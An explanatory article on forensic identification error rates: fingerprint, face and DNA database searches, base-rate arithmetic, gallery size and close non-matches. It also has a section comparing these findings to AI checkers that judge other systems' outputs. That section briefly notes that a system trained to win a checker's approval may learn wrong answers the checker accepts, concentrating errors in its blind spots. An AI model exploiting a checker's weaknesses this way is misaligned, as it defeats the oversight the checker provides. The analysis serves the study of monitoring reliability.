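# Forensic identification error studies and what they imply for AI systems that check other systems' outputs

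## How forensic searches work and what counts as an error

Forensic identification means working out which person or object left a trace, such as a fingerprint on a bag, a face in a video still or a bloodstain. Examiners once compared a trace mainly with samples from people the police already suspected. With computer databases, they can also search for it in a *gallery*, a collection of known fingerprints, faces or DNA profiles that may hold many millions of entries. The search returns the entries that most resemble the trace, whether or not the true source is in the gallery, and somebody has to judge whether any of them is the right one. That judgement is sometimes wrong, and police have arrested innocent people as a result.

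Some AI systems now divide work in a similar way. One system produces answers, code or actions, and another, called a *checker*, decides whether they are acceptable. The checker is often a language model that reads the output. Forensic scientists have spent decades measuring how often their version of this process fails, and why. Whether a given finding applies to AI depends on how the forensic and AI procedures each work.

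### From crime scene to report

A *latent print* is an accidental impression of the ridged skin on a finger, palm or foot. The FBI Laboratory's handling of latent prints around 2004 is a good example because the US Department of Justice (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General later examined it step by step in *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues*.

Laboratory staff bring out the latent print with powder or chemicals and photograph it. It is usually only a fragment of a fingerprint, often smeared or stretched. The prints on file, called exemplars, are generally much clearer because they are taken in controlled settings, such as during an arrest. If the police have a suspect, the examiner compares that person's prints first. The examiner searches the database only if that comparison finds no match or there is no suspect.

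To run a search, the examiner marks the places on the latent where a ridge ends or splits in two, recording the position and direction of each on a computer screen. The examiner deliberately leaves some out. FBI examiners had learned that points in tightly curved areas, or in two clusters with an unclear gap between them, could make the software miss the true source. They also narrowed the search by finger, sex or pattern type, because the system could search at most 30 percent of the main criminal file at a time. The software then compared the marked points with the prints on file, gave each print a *match score* for similarity, and returned a *candidate list* of the 10 or 20 prints with the highest scores.

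The databases used in that search held over 470 million prints from 47 million people. In 2026 the FBI said its repository for latent searches held 650 million records and was searched about 24,800 times a month, according to Biometric Update's *FBI seeks industry input on biometric algorithms for NGI modernization*.

In the FBI searches that ended in an identification, the software gave the identified candidate the top score over 80 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates the software's accuracy a little, because it excludes the large majority of searches, which ended without an identification, and because the examiners had seen the scores before they decided. Controlled tests give a cleaner measure. *Latent Fingerprint Examination* (Thompson, Black and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2010 government test in which the best system searched a gallery of 100,000 exemplars and ranked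 the true source first for only 66.7 percent of 1,114 latents. Algorithms have improved a great deal since. Biometric Update's *ELFT shows improvements in latent fingerprint biometrics accuracy* reports a miss rate of 1.94 percent for a more recent one, but on a different test that counted a search as successful if the source was among the top five candidates.

Even a very good ranking doesn't establish who left the print. Thompson and colleagues stress that developers designed these systems to find the most similar prints on file, not to decide whether any of them came from the same source as the latent print. If the true source isn't on file, the system ranks a print from another source first. The FBI therefore had no rule that let a score count towards an identification, and its examiners said they paid more attention to the gap between the first candidate and the rest than to the score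 itself.

The decision belongs to the examiner, who works through four steps that the profession abbreviates to ACE-V:

- **Analysis.** The examiner studies the latent alone and judges whether it holds enough detail to compare. This should happen before any look at an exemplar, because a clear print can lead the eye to "find" the same features in a murky one. Several examiners admitted to the inspectors that in practice they go back and revise their reading of the latent during the comparison.
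- **Comparison.** The examiner puts latent and exemplar side by side and checks the overall pattern, then the ridge endings and splits, and sometimes details as small as pores.
- **Evaluation.** The examiner draws a conclusion. The FBI set no minimum number of agreeing features, whereas a 2002 survey found European countries that required anywhere from 8 to 16. A single genuine difference rules a match out, but a difference that comes from smearing or pressure doesn't count, and it is the examiner who decides which kind it is.
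- **Verification.** A second examiner repeats the work. At the FBI in 2004 this was compulsory only for identifications, and the second examiner knew that a colleague had already made one. Practice varies: NIST's *Latent Print Examination and Human Factors*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that some agencies hide the first result, an arrangement known as *blind verification*.

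The final report could be very short, because FBI examiners had to state whose print it was but not which features had persuaded them or how they had explained away any differences. A supervisor reviewed the paperwork without re-examining the prints.

Face searches work in much the same way, except that the software derives its own numerical description of the face, so nobody has to mark features by hand. DNA searches differ more. A laboratory reduces a clean sample from one person to a short list of numbers, the lengths of certain repeated stretches of DNA, and the search looks for profiles with the same numbers. Since geneticists know roughly how common each length is, they can estimate how rarely a stranger's profile would match. Mixed or degraded samples still require a good deal of judgement. For fingerprints, Thompson and colleagues found no adequate scientific basis for saying how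 rare a given set of features is, so examiners have to rely on their own sense of "enough agreement" rather than a calculation.

### Conclusions and errors

An examiner who looks at a latent print reaches one of four conclusions. *No value* means that the latent is too poor to use. *Exclusion* means that the latent and the comparison print come from different sources, *identification* means that they come from the same source, and *inconclusive* means that the examiner cannot tell.

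An "identification" is now a weaker claim than it was in 2004. It then meant a common source "to the exclusion of all others", and FBI examiners offered it with complete certainty. In *Friction Ridge Analysis and Comparison* (2025), a crime laboratory's manual, it means that the examiner would not expect to see the same arrangement of detail in a print from another source. Inconclusive findings may also become more specific. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Friction Ridge Examination Conclusions* (2023), a draft US standard, splits "inconclusive" into three categories, so that an examiner can report that the evidence leans one way. The draft also bars examiners from claiming a zero or negligible error rate.

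Researchers can score these conclusions only when they know the truth, so they build test pairs that are *mated* (both prints come from the same finger) or *nonmated* (the prints come from different fingers). Two outcomes are plainly errors. A *false match* is an identification on a nonmated pair, and a *false exclusion* is an exclusion on a mated pair. The profession treats a false match as much worse because it can put an innocent person in prison, and examiners accept more false exclusions and inconclusive results to avoid it.

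It is harder to say whether an "inconclusive" decision can be an error. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin, Buscaglia and colleagues, 2011) counts only false matches and false exclusions as errors, because there is no known correct answer to whether a smudged print holds enough information for a decision. For NIST, the answer depends on who is using the error rate. A juror hears only about definite conclusions and needs to know how often those are wrong. For the police, an inconclusive decision on a usable print is also a loss. Some undecided cases are also recorded as "no value", because some FBI examiners who could neither identify nor exclude went back and reclassified the latent that way. Error rates that leave out different sets of undecided cases are therefore not directly comparable.

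### The error rate is not the share of matches that are wrong

Suppose that an examiner wrongly identifies 1 percent of nonmated pairs. It is tempting to conclude that 1 percent of this examiner's identifications are wrong. That doesn't follow, because the first figure is a share of nonmated pairs and the second is a share of identifications. The link between them is the mix of pairs that reach the examiner's desk. Write *p* for the share of pairs that are mated, *t* for the share of mated pairs that the examiner identifies, and *f* for the share of nonmated pairs that the examiner wrongly identifies. The share of identifications that are correct, or *precision*, is then

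$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

NIST gives an example in which *t* is 98 percent and *f* is 1 percent. If 800 of 1,000 pairs are mated, the examiner makes 784 correct identifications and 2 wrong ones, for a precision of 99.7 percent. If only 100 are mated, the examiner makes 98 correct identifications and 9 wrong ones, and precision drops to 92 percent even though the examiner is just as skilled.

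Database searches push towards the low end of that range. A list of 20 candidates will usually contain one print from the right finger at most, and often none. (The wrong ones are also unusually similar to the latent, which tends to raise *f* itself, and more so as the gallery grows.)

Official sources sometimes confuse the share of nonmated comparisons that end in a false match with the share of declared matches that are wrong. Ulery and colleagues ran a *black-box study*, which gives examiners pairs with known answers and scores only their conclusions, and found 6 false matches in 4,083 comparisons of nonmated pairs, or 0.1 percent. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) describes this as one wrong answer in every 1,000 declared matches. That is close to right for this test, where 99.8 percent of identifications were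 correct, but only because the examiners made about as many identifications as comparisons of nonmated pairs. In a later test by Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, each examiner got four nonmated pairs for every mated one. False matches made up 0.2 percent of responses to nonmated pairs, but the published rates, applied to the response counts in To and Cuellar (2026), *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, imply that roughly 1.3 percent of identifications were wrong, about six times as much.

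### Checkers for AI outputs

The same arithmetic gives a worse result for an AI checker that looks for rare failures. If 0.1 percent of 1,000,000 outputs are bad, a checker that catches 95 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones will flag 950 bad outputs and 9,990 good ones.

| | Bad outputs | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
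| Passed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under 9 percent of the flags are right, so a reviewer will see more than ten good outputs for each bad one. The checker also misses 50 bad outputs. Catching every bad output would raise the share of correct flags only to about 9 percent, while cutting the wrong flags from 1 percent of good outputs to 0.1 percent would raise it to nearly half.

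In this example the checker judges each output once, on its own. Developers also use checkers for selection, where a system makes many attempts at one problem and the checker picks one that passes. The two tasks are easy to confuse because the same model with the same instructions can do both. When a checker judges outputs one at a time, doubling the number of outputs of the same kind doubles the number of mistakes but leaves the error rate unchanged. Only selection resembles a gallery search, because each extra attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to look right, much as each extra print in a gallery is another chance for a stranger's print to resemble the latent. Forensic findings about gallery size therefore don't apply directly to a monitor that reads each output once, though the base-rate arithmetic applies to both tasks.

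The vocabulary is a trap here. To a fingerprint examiner a "false positive" is a wrong match. In AI monitoring the positive result is usually the flag, so a "false positive" is a good output that the checker stopped. One lets the wrong thing through and the other blocks the right thing. "False alarm" is no safer by itself, since NIST uses it for a wrong match. The least ambiguous course is to speak of false matches and false exclusions by examiners, and of *false acceptances* (a checker passes a wrong output) and *false alarms* (it rejects or flags a good one) by checkers. For selection, the parts then line up like this:

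| Forensic search | Selection by an AI checker |
|---|---|
| Latent print | Problem to solve |
| Gallery | Pool of attempted answers |
| Close non-match (a very similar print from another source) | Wrong answer that looks right |
| Match scores and candidate list | Scores and ranking of answers |
| Examiner | Checker |
| False match | False acceptance |
| False exclusion | False alarm |

The analogy between fingerprint searches and AI pipelines is loose. A latent print has exactly one source, but a problem may have many good answers. In a fingerprint search, the software's score only ranks the candidates, and an examiner with access to more detail makes the decision. An AI pipeline may use one score both to rank the answers and to accept the top one, with no separate check like the examiner's.

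Human examiners also get tired, and they hear things about the case that they would do better not to know. Some forensic safeguards address these problems and may do little for software. But two copies of one model can be expected to share most of their blind spots, which is less likely with two different examiners.

The most important difference between checking fingerprints and checking AI outputs is probably where the lookalikes come from. Close non-matches between fingerprints arise by chance, and a large search can turn them up. AI outputs often come from a system whose developers trained it to win the approval of the same checker or a very similar one. Such training can reward wrong answers that the checker accepts as well as good ones, so errors may be concentrated where the checker is weakest. An error rate measured on chance lookalikes would then underestimate how often the checker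 accepts wrong answers.

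## Why larger searches produce more false matches

A short calculation shows how quickly the risk from chance lookalikes builds up as a gallery grows.

### The chance of a false match somewhere in the search

Suppose that the software declares a match whenever a match score passes a set threshold, and let *p* now stand for the chance that this happens with one nonmated entry. The chance that it doesn't happen is 1 − *p*. If the search covers *N* nonmated entries that all have the same *p* and are independent of each other, the chance of no false match at all is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

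$$1-(1-p)^N$$

and the expected number of false matches is *Np*.

If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search of a 1,000-entry gallery has a 0.1 percent chance of producing at least one. The chance rises to 63 percent in a gallery of 1 million, and in a gallery of 100 million a false match is practically certain, with about 100 expected. To hold the chance to 1 percent in a search of 1 million entries, the error rate per comparison, *p*, has to be about 1 in 100 million. The same arithmetic applies when an AI checker picks from many attempted answers.

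The formula assumes that a false match with one entry doesn't change the chance of a false match with another. This isn't true of real searches. The expected number of false matches is still *Np* if *p* is the average over all comparisons, but the false matches may be concentrated in a few searches. Suppose that 1 search photograph in 100 is so blurred that its *p* is 1 in 10,000, while the other 99 never produce a false match. The average *p* is still one in a million, so searches of 1 million entries still produce an average of one false match each. But the blurred photograph produces about 100 and the others produce none.

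Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation, shows that a tiny image, 32 pixels by 24, can score high against a photograph of somebody else. The false match rate also depends on who is in the picture. Grother gives figures for one algorithm that compares pairs of faces, using a fixed threshold and only men aged 20 to 35. For two men born in the same country, the highlighted rates run from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550. For many pairs of men from different parts of the world, the rate is 1 in a million or lower. A gallery full of people of the searched person's age, sex and ancestry is therefore more likely to produce a false match than its size suggests.

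Relatives of the source are even more likely to produce false matches. In *The influence of relatives on the efficiency and error rate of familial searching*, Rohlfs, Murphy and colleagues (2013) simulated the procedure California uses to look for a close relative when a DNA search fails to find the source. The procedure mistook unrelated people for a parent, child or sibling of the source at rates between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but it mistook first cousins in the male line for full siblings 3 to 18 percent of the time, depending on the population. An error rate measured on unrelated people is therefore far too low for a database that contains such cousins.

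### Closer lookalikes on a list of the same length

Many searches use no threshold and instead return a fixed number of candidates, say 20, whatever the size of the gallery. A larger gallery can make the examiner's job harder even though the number of comparisons stays the same.

Telling a true match from a false one gets harder as the gallery grows, because the candidates are the most similar entries from a larger pool. The highest-scoring of 1,000 nonmated entries, which come from people who did not leave the trace, typically has a score that about 1 stranger in 1,000 would reach, compared with only 1 in 1 million for the highest-scoring of 1 million. Strangers lower on the list also resemble the trace more closely. The 20th stranger on a list from a gallery of 1 million is about as similar to the trace as the top stranger from a gallery of 50,000.

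If strangers' scores followed a bell curve, the highest would lie about 3.1 standard deviations above the average in a gallery of 1,000, 4.8 in a gallery of 1 million and 5.6 in a gallery of 100 million. The highest score keeps rising as the gallery grows, though more and more slowly. The true source's score doesn't rise with it, because it depends only on the trace and on the print or photograph on file. If the trace is a smudge, that score may be modest, and in a large enough gallery some stranger will score higher.

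### Tests on galleries of millions

In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), algorithms searched a gallery of 12 million people, with one mugshot each, for 331,201 people who were not in it. The two most accurate algorithms could limit false matches to about 1 in 400 of these searches before their miss rates began to rise steeply. That is roughly one false match in 5 billion comparisons if the software compares the photograph with every entry separately, which not every algorithm does.

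Stricter thresholds made the algorithms miss more true matches. When false matches were limited to 1 in 1,000 searches, the two best algorithms missed 3 to 5 percent of the people who were in the gallery. With no threshold, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1 percent of searches. The gap exists because some strangers, including twins and lookalikes, score higher than some true matches, whose scores drop when a photograph is poor or many years old. A few apparent strangers are the person being searched for, on file under a second identity, so the test counts some correct matches as false.

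If a gallery grows and the threshold stays the same, false matches rise roughly in proportion to the gallery's size, unless the algorithm adjusts its scores for gallery size, as some do. NIST's comparison does not show this rise because it held the false match rate at 1 search in 100. Holding that rate in a larger gallery generally means raising the threshold, which produces extra misses instead of extra false matches. Miss rates rose only slowly as the gallery grew from 640,000 to 12 million people, and the age of the photographs made much more difference.

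Algorithms have improved since. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15 percent for one of the best, again with false matches in 1 search in 1,000, although the test images may not be the same. NIST relaunched its test of large fingerprint searches in 2025 after a 13-year gap. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale in latest NIST result* reports that one company's algorithm missed 0.03 percent of true matches among 1.6 million images, while at most 1 search in 1,000 produced a false match. Those searches used index-finger exemplars, not latents.

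Better software has not eliminated false matches between close relatives. In June 2026, Grother still listed twins, siblings and mislabelled identities as the reasons high-scoring false matches mix with true matches in a gallery of 12 million. About 3 percent of babies born in the United States are twins or other multiples, so any national gallery contains many of them.

All of these error rates depend on a score threshold, but police investigating a crime usually ask for a list of candidates regardless of score. The software then returns candidates even when the person isn't in the gallery, so Grother and colleagues put its false positive rate for such searches at 100 percent.

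### Comparisons that nobody counts

An examiner can search without using a database, and without realizing it. Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024), in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, explain how this happens when an examiner tries to show that a particular tool cut a particular wire. The examiner uses the tool to cut a sheet of the same metal, then slides the end of the wire along the cut edge under a microscope and looks for a place where the fine scratches line up.

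Each position along the blade's edge where the wire could be compared is another chance for a coincidental match. In the paper's example, the blade is 15 mm long and the wire is 2 mm thick, so the edge has room for 7.5 positions that don't overlap. The blade leaves two scratched edges, which makes at least 15 comparisons. A computer that moves the wire along one pixel at a time makes about 40,000. Neighbouring positions share nearly all their scratches, so there are far fewer than 40,000 independent chances, and the paper treats that figure as an upper limit. Tools with more cutting surfaces and test cuts at several angles add more comparisons.

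The paper then applies the search formula. It found no black-box studies of cut wires, so it uses error rates from three studies of bullet scratches and firing-pin marks. These rates range from 0.45 to 7.24 percent, with a pooled value of 2 percent.

| Error rate of one comparison | Chance of a false match in 10 comparisons | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.24% | 52.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
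| 2.00% (pooled) | 18.3% | 86.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.70% | 6.8% | 50.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.45% | 4.5% | 36.6% | 98.9% |

At the pooled rate, the 15 comparisons in the wire example give a 26 percent chance of a false match. (The paper calls these figures "false discovery rates", a term for the share of declared matches that are wrong, but the formula needs the share of nonmated comparisons that end in a false match.) Vanderplas and colleagues question whether such comparisons, as examiners now make them, are reliable enough for a trial.

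The 26 percent is calculated rather than observed, and it could be well off. Examiners in the bullet and firing-pin studies also had to line up the marks, so the borrowed rates may already include some hidden comparisons. An examiner also looks for the best position on a wire and makes one decision, rather than 15 separate ones. On the other hand, in a later talk, *Hidden Multiple Comparisons Increase Forensic Error Rates*, Vanderplas (2025) argues that 2 percent is probably too low for wires, which carry a shorter run of scratches that depends more on the angle of the cut.

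It is much less doubtful that larger searches produce more false matches than how many more they produce, and adding tools makes the problem worse. Vanderplas counted about 982 cm of easily accessible blade at home, enough to place a 2 mm wire in nearly 5,000 separate positions. Yet at the trial of a man named Genrich, an examiner testified that three of the defendant's tools were the only ones in the world that could have made certain marks on the remains of four bombs.

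Database searches involve even more comparisons. According to the paper, for a modest gallery of 1,000 entries, the error rate of a single comparison must be no higher than about 1 in 10,000 to keep the chance of a false match under 10 percent. The paper also cites the wrongful accusation of Brandon Mayfield after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, where the size of the FBI's fingerprint database made it easier to find an unusually similar print from a different person.

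Reports of forensic examinations usually give one conclusion and leave out the number of comparisons behind it. Vanderplas and colleagues want examiners to report the length of blade they searched and the length of the mark on the wire. For a database search, they want the number of items searched, the number of results returned and the number compared by hand. For example, a firearms examiner who searches 1,000 entries, asks for the 20 closest and examines 5 of them should report all three figures. In the 2025 talk, Vanderplas adds that defence lawyers should find out whether the examiner saw the search results from the start.

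### What a DNA database hit is worth

Even with a full record of the search, someone has to decide how much the size of the database should weaken the match as evidence. Statisticians have argued about this for decades over DNA matches, where *p* is the chance that a random person has the profile found at the crime scene.

Pawitan (2021), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, illustrates the problem with a card trick. You would be impressed if a magician put a card aside, asked you to name any card and then revealed that it was the one you named, but not if the magician searched the whole deck for your card. A DNA match with someone the police already suspected is like the first trick, and a match from a database search seems more like the second.

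The dispute concerns the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the match is if the person is the source than if somebody else is. For an existing suspect, it is 1/*p*. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended dividing the ratio by the number of people in the database. With 14 million profiles, a ratio of 1 billion would fall to about 70. Donnelly and Friedman replied in 1999 that the match is, if anything, slightly stronger evidence than usual, because the search has also ruled out everybody else in the database. Pawitan's own analysis leaves the ratio at 1/*p*.

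Slooten and Meester (2017), in *Forensic identification*, show that much of this dispute is about which question the likelihood ratio is being used to answer. The odds that a person is the source are the odds before the DNA evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and each version of the ratio has to be used with its own starting odds. In one of their examples, 1 person in 10 million has the profile, the database holds 100,000 people, and there is a 20 percent chance that the source is one of them. Suppose also that the test never misses the true source and that, before the search, everyone in the database is equally likely to be the source. The search returns exactly one match.

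| Treatment of the ratio | Likelihood ratio | Starting odds that go with it | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by database size | 100 | 1 to 4 that the source is in the database | 25 to 1 |
| Leave unchanged | 10 million | 2.5 to 1 million for this person against everyone outside the database | 25 to 1 |
| Increase | 12.5 million | 2 to 1 million for this person against everyone else | 25 to 1 |

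All three give the same answer if each ratio is used with the starting odds that go with it. One mistake is to apply the reduced ratio of 100 to the tiny starting odds for one person, which counts the size of the database twice. The opposite mistake is to multiply the full ratio of 10 million by the 1-to-4 odds for the whole database. Pawitan ends with a formula that combines those two quantities, and a juror who mistook the result for odds would get 2.5 million to 1 instead of 25 to 1.

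In court, 1/*p* has the practical advantage of containing no starting odds. Slooten and Meester note that an expert is supposed to report the strength of the evidence and leave the starting odds to the court. But a jury that hears only "10 million" may not realise how small those odds are when the police had no other reason to suspect the person.

A larger database changes the picture in two ways that look contradictory. In the same example, suppose that the police expand the database from 100,000 people to 2 million, and that this raises the chance that it contains the source from 20 to 50 percent. The smaller database produces an average of 0.01 chance matches per search, and the larger one 0.2. The formulas of Slooten and Meester then give these results for 1,000 searches:

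| Searches that return exactly one match | Right person | Wrong person | Odds that the match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of 100,000 | 198 | 8 | 25 to 1 |
| Database of 2 million | 409 | 82 | 5 to 1 |
| Of these, match is among the original 100,000 | 164 | 4 | 40 to 1 |
| Of these, match is among the 1.9 million added | 246 | 78 | about 3 to 1 |

When the database grows from 100,000 people to 2 million, the police get a single match in 49 percent of searches instead of 21 percent. They find the right person about twice as often but the wrong person about ten times as often, so a single match is less reliable on average. If the match is with one of the original 100,000 people, though, the odds that it is right rise from 25 to 1 to 40 to 1, because the search has also ruled out another 1.9 million people as possible sources.

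The average falls because most single matches now come from the added group. Each person in that group was about 13 times less likely to be the source than someone in the original database, but just as likely to match by chance. A match therefore becomes stronger evidence if it is still the only one after the search is enlarged, even though the typical single match from a larger database may be weaker evidence.

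Much depends on *q*, the chance that the true source is in the database. Averaged over all unique matches from a database of *n* people, the odds that the match is right are

$$\frac{1}{np}\times\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Doubling the size of the database improves these odds only if *q*/(1 − *q*) more than doubles. If the database is a random sample of the population, the odds always improve as it grows. They can get worse if the police add the most likely offenders first and then less and less likely people. Slooten and Meester model this for a population of 20 million and a profile that 1 in 100 million people have. The odds are 105 to 1 with 50,000 people in the database, 20 to 1 with 5 million, and 24 to 1 with 10 million.

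If *q* is 1, the source is certainly in the database and a unique match must be right, whereas if *q* is 0, every match is wrong. Pawitan gives the example of a database of dead criminals and objects that the Donnelly and Friedman ratio stays at 1/*p* even there. That is a fair point about the ratio, but the final odds are still zero because the starting odds are zero for everyone in such a database.

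For complete DNA profiles, the danger from chance matches is small. The FBI's database held about 20 million profiles in 2021. If *p* is one in a billion, which Pawitan treats as an ordinary value, about one search in 50 would turn up an unrelated person by chance. The danger is greater for partial profiles, because more people match them.

With faces and fingerprints, *p* depends on the quality of the image and on the examiner, and *q* is usually a guess. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a way to classify the result of a face search by whether the person is in the gallery. The method works only with newer face-matching software, where its accuracy was similar across demographic groups. A warning that the person is probably not in the gallery could save an investigator from considering a list that contains only other people.

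### The person who reads the list

This arithmetic does not give the rate at which innocent people end up identified, because a person still has to look at the candidates. Grother and colleagues did not test human accuracy in forensic work.

The search formula can't reliably predict how often examiners will make false matches. If an examiner compared 20 nonmated candidates and had a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly identifying each one, the formula would give a 2 percent chance of a false match. With a 1 percent chance for each, it would give 18 percent. But the formula treats the 20 decisions as independent, when the same smudge affects all of them and an examiner who settles on one candidate may look less closely at the rest. An error rate from randomly chosen pairs would also be too low for the close lookalikes that a search returns. To find out how much too low, and whether a good examiner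 spots the small differences that the software's score misses, researchers have to give examiners close non-matches and count the errors.

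## Tests of fingerprint examiners on pairs with known answers

In tests with known answers, examiners have wrongly matched between about 0.1 and 28 percent of nonmated pairs. The high and low figures can both be right, because the high ones come from a few pairs that researchers chose for their close resemblance, while the low ones are averages over 150 or more pairs, most of which almost no examiner matched. It is less clear whether examiners make more false matches now that their searches cover many more fingers.

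### The test behind the 0.1 percent figure

The 6 false matches in 4,083 comparisons come from a test that the FBI and its contractor Noblis ran in 2009 and published in 2011 as *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*. The researchers collected latents from 21 people under controlled conditions, so they knew which finger had left each one. They made 744 pairs, 520 mated and 224 nonmated, and gave about 100 to each of 169 examiners. The software first showed the latent alone, then showed the exemplar only if the examiner judged the latent usable. The examiners had several weeks and could not go back to an earlier pair.

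The researchers wanted the nonmated pairs to be as hard as those from a real search, so they searched the FBI's database, which then held 580 million fingers. They searched with a clear print of the finger that had left the latent, cropped to the part the latent showed, instead of the latent itself. For just over half of the nonmated pairs, they used the top-ranked candidate. For 18 percent, an experienced examiner picked the hardest of the 20 candidates, and for the other 29 percent, the examiner picked a neighbouring finger of the person who had left the latent.

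Three of the six false matches involved candidates that the examiner had picked as the hardest of 20, two involved neighbouring fingers and one involved a top-ranked candidate. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the pairs, the false match rate was about 0.4 percent for the hand-picked candidates and 0.05 percent for the top-ranked ones. These two rates rest on four errors, far too few to establish a difference, but one would expect such a gap if the choice of pairs strongly affects the false match rate.

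The examiners who made the six false matches rated only two of those comparisons "difficult". Four of the five latent prints involved came from galvanized metal, and the laboratory's processing had left some of their ridges light instead of dark. One examiner made two false matches in a row.

False exclusions were far more common than false identifications. Examiners excluded the true source in 450 of 5,969 mated comparisons, or 7.5 percent, and 85 percent of examiners did so at least once. Yet 65 percent said they knew of no false exclusion they had made since their training. Distorted prints caused many of these errors. In one case the finger had twisted while touching the surface, and of the 29 examiners who saw the latent print, 13 excluded the correct finger and none identified it.

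The 95 percent confidence interval for the false match rate runs from 0.06 to 0.3 percent. Ulery and colleagues warn that it is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every decision as independent even though the same examiners and pairs appear many times. The interval also applies only to examiners and prints like those in the study.

### Miami-Dade and the figure of 1 in 18

A test by the Miami-Dade Police Department gave a much higher rate. *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) reports the answers of 109 examiners to a set of 80 latents. The examiners compared each usable latent with the finger and palm prints of three people. The true source was among the three for 56 of the latents and absent for the other 24. This is closer to casework than comparing a single pair, because the examiner has to find the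 right finger as well as the right person.

The examiners made 42 false matches. Pacheco and colleagues calculated a false match rate of 3.0 percent, or 4.2 percent excluding inconclusive answers. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed telling jurors that false matches might occur in as many as 1 in 18 cases. PCAST based this figure on 5.4 percent, the upper end of the confidence interval around the 4.2 percent rate.

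Ausdemore, Hendricks and Neumann (2018), in *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination*, show that the 3.0 percent figure is miscalculated. The 42 false matches come from the whole test, and 39 of them happened when the true source was among the three people. But the calculation divides them by only 1,398, the sum of the 1,359 decisions that examiners made when the source was absent and those 39 errors. It leaves out more than 3,000 other decisions in which the source was present and the examiner didn't make a false match.

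They also found that the examiner had named the right person but the wrong finger in 35 of the 42 cases, and the wrong person in the other 7.

| What the calculation counts | False matches | Decisions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami-Dade's main figure | 42 | 1,398 | 3.0% |
| The same, without inconclusive answers | 42 | 995 | 4.2% |
| All definite conclusions in the test | 42 | 3,687 | 1.1% |
| All decisions, wrong person only | 7 | 4,536 | 0.15% |
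| Source absent | 3 | 1,359 | 0.2% |

As a check, Ausdemore and colleagues simulated the test 1,000 times with a false match rate of 3.0 percent for every decision. The simulations nearly always produced between 109 and 157 false matches, compared with 42 in the actual test. They did not simulate a rate of 1 in 18, which would have produced even more.

The figure of 1 in 18 is therefore wrong, but the right one isn't necessarily 0.2 percent. The 35 wrong fingers may not matter to a juror who wants to know whether the defendant touched the object, but they do matter if the question is whether examiners can tell similar prints apart. An examiner who truly believed that a latent print of the right index finger matched the same person's right middle finger might have made the same mistake if that middle finger had belonged to someone else. Pacheco and colleagues thought that many of the 42 errors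 were clerical, such as writing down the wrong finger number, but they couldn't be certain. The 0.2 percent figure is a good guide to examiners' judgement only if most of the 35 were clerical errors.

### Tests on close non-matches

Other researchers have sought the most misleading pairs. Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022), in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, define a close non-match as a print from another source that agrees with the latent well enough to have misled an examiner. This definition accounts for part of the high error rate on such pairs, because it includes only prints that have already misled someone.

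In 2012 Langenburg and colleagues gave 158 experts a set of cases, five of which contained close non-matches from a search of about 600 million fingerprint images, and reported a false match rate of 2.2 percent. In 2013 Neumann and colleagues found that 11 of 124 examiners made a false match on one pair. Liu and colleagues later showed the same pair to 29 experienced examiners, and 3 got it wrong.

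The highest false-match rates come from China. Koehler and Liu (2020), in *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, describe a compulsory online proficiency test for 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies that included two close non-matches, one of which Neumann and Liu had also used. False matches made up 17 of 107 answers (15.9 percent) on that pair and 27 of 96 (28.1 percent) on the other, for a combined rate of 21.7 percent.

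Some features of this test could have raised the rate. Each pair had eight points of agreement, which the examiners saw before a ninth point that disagreed. The instructions also discouraged "inconclusive", as Chinese casework practice does, so it was harder for examiners with doubts to avoid a decision. Examiners who made false matches often mentioned no important difference between the prints in their comments. Fewer noticed differences and explained them away.

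Collecting one answer per agency probably didn't raise the false match rate. The agencies had five days and used "high-level" examiners, and any discussion among colleagues should have prevented some errors. Missing answers don't explain much of the rate either. If all 125 agencies had answered and none of the missing ones had made a false match, the rates would still be 13.6 and 21.6 percent.

The reused pair gives the best evidence of what went wrong. Three different groups of examiners made false matches on it at rates of 8.9, 10.3 and 15.9 percent. The highest rate is less than twice the lowest, and the difference could be chance. The average rate in the 2011 test was about 60 to 100 times lower. Most of that gap must therefore come from the pair itself, and much less from the Chinese agencies or the rules of their test.

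Two pairs cannot show how often examiners meet prints this deceptive in their work. The confidence intervals that Koehler and Liu report, 9.5 to 24.2 percent for one pair and 19.4 to 38.2 percent for the other, account for the choice of agencies but not the choice of pairs. An average over many pairs, however, can hide a few that mislead many examiners. If 22 percent of examiners wrongly matched 1 nonmated pair in 100 and none wrongly matched the other 99, the average false match rate would be about 0.2 percent.

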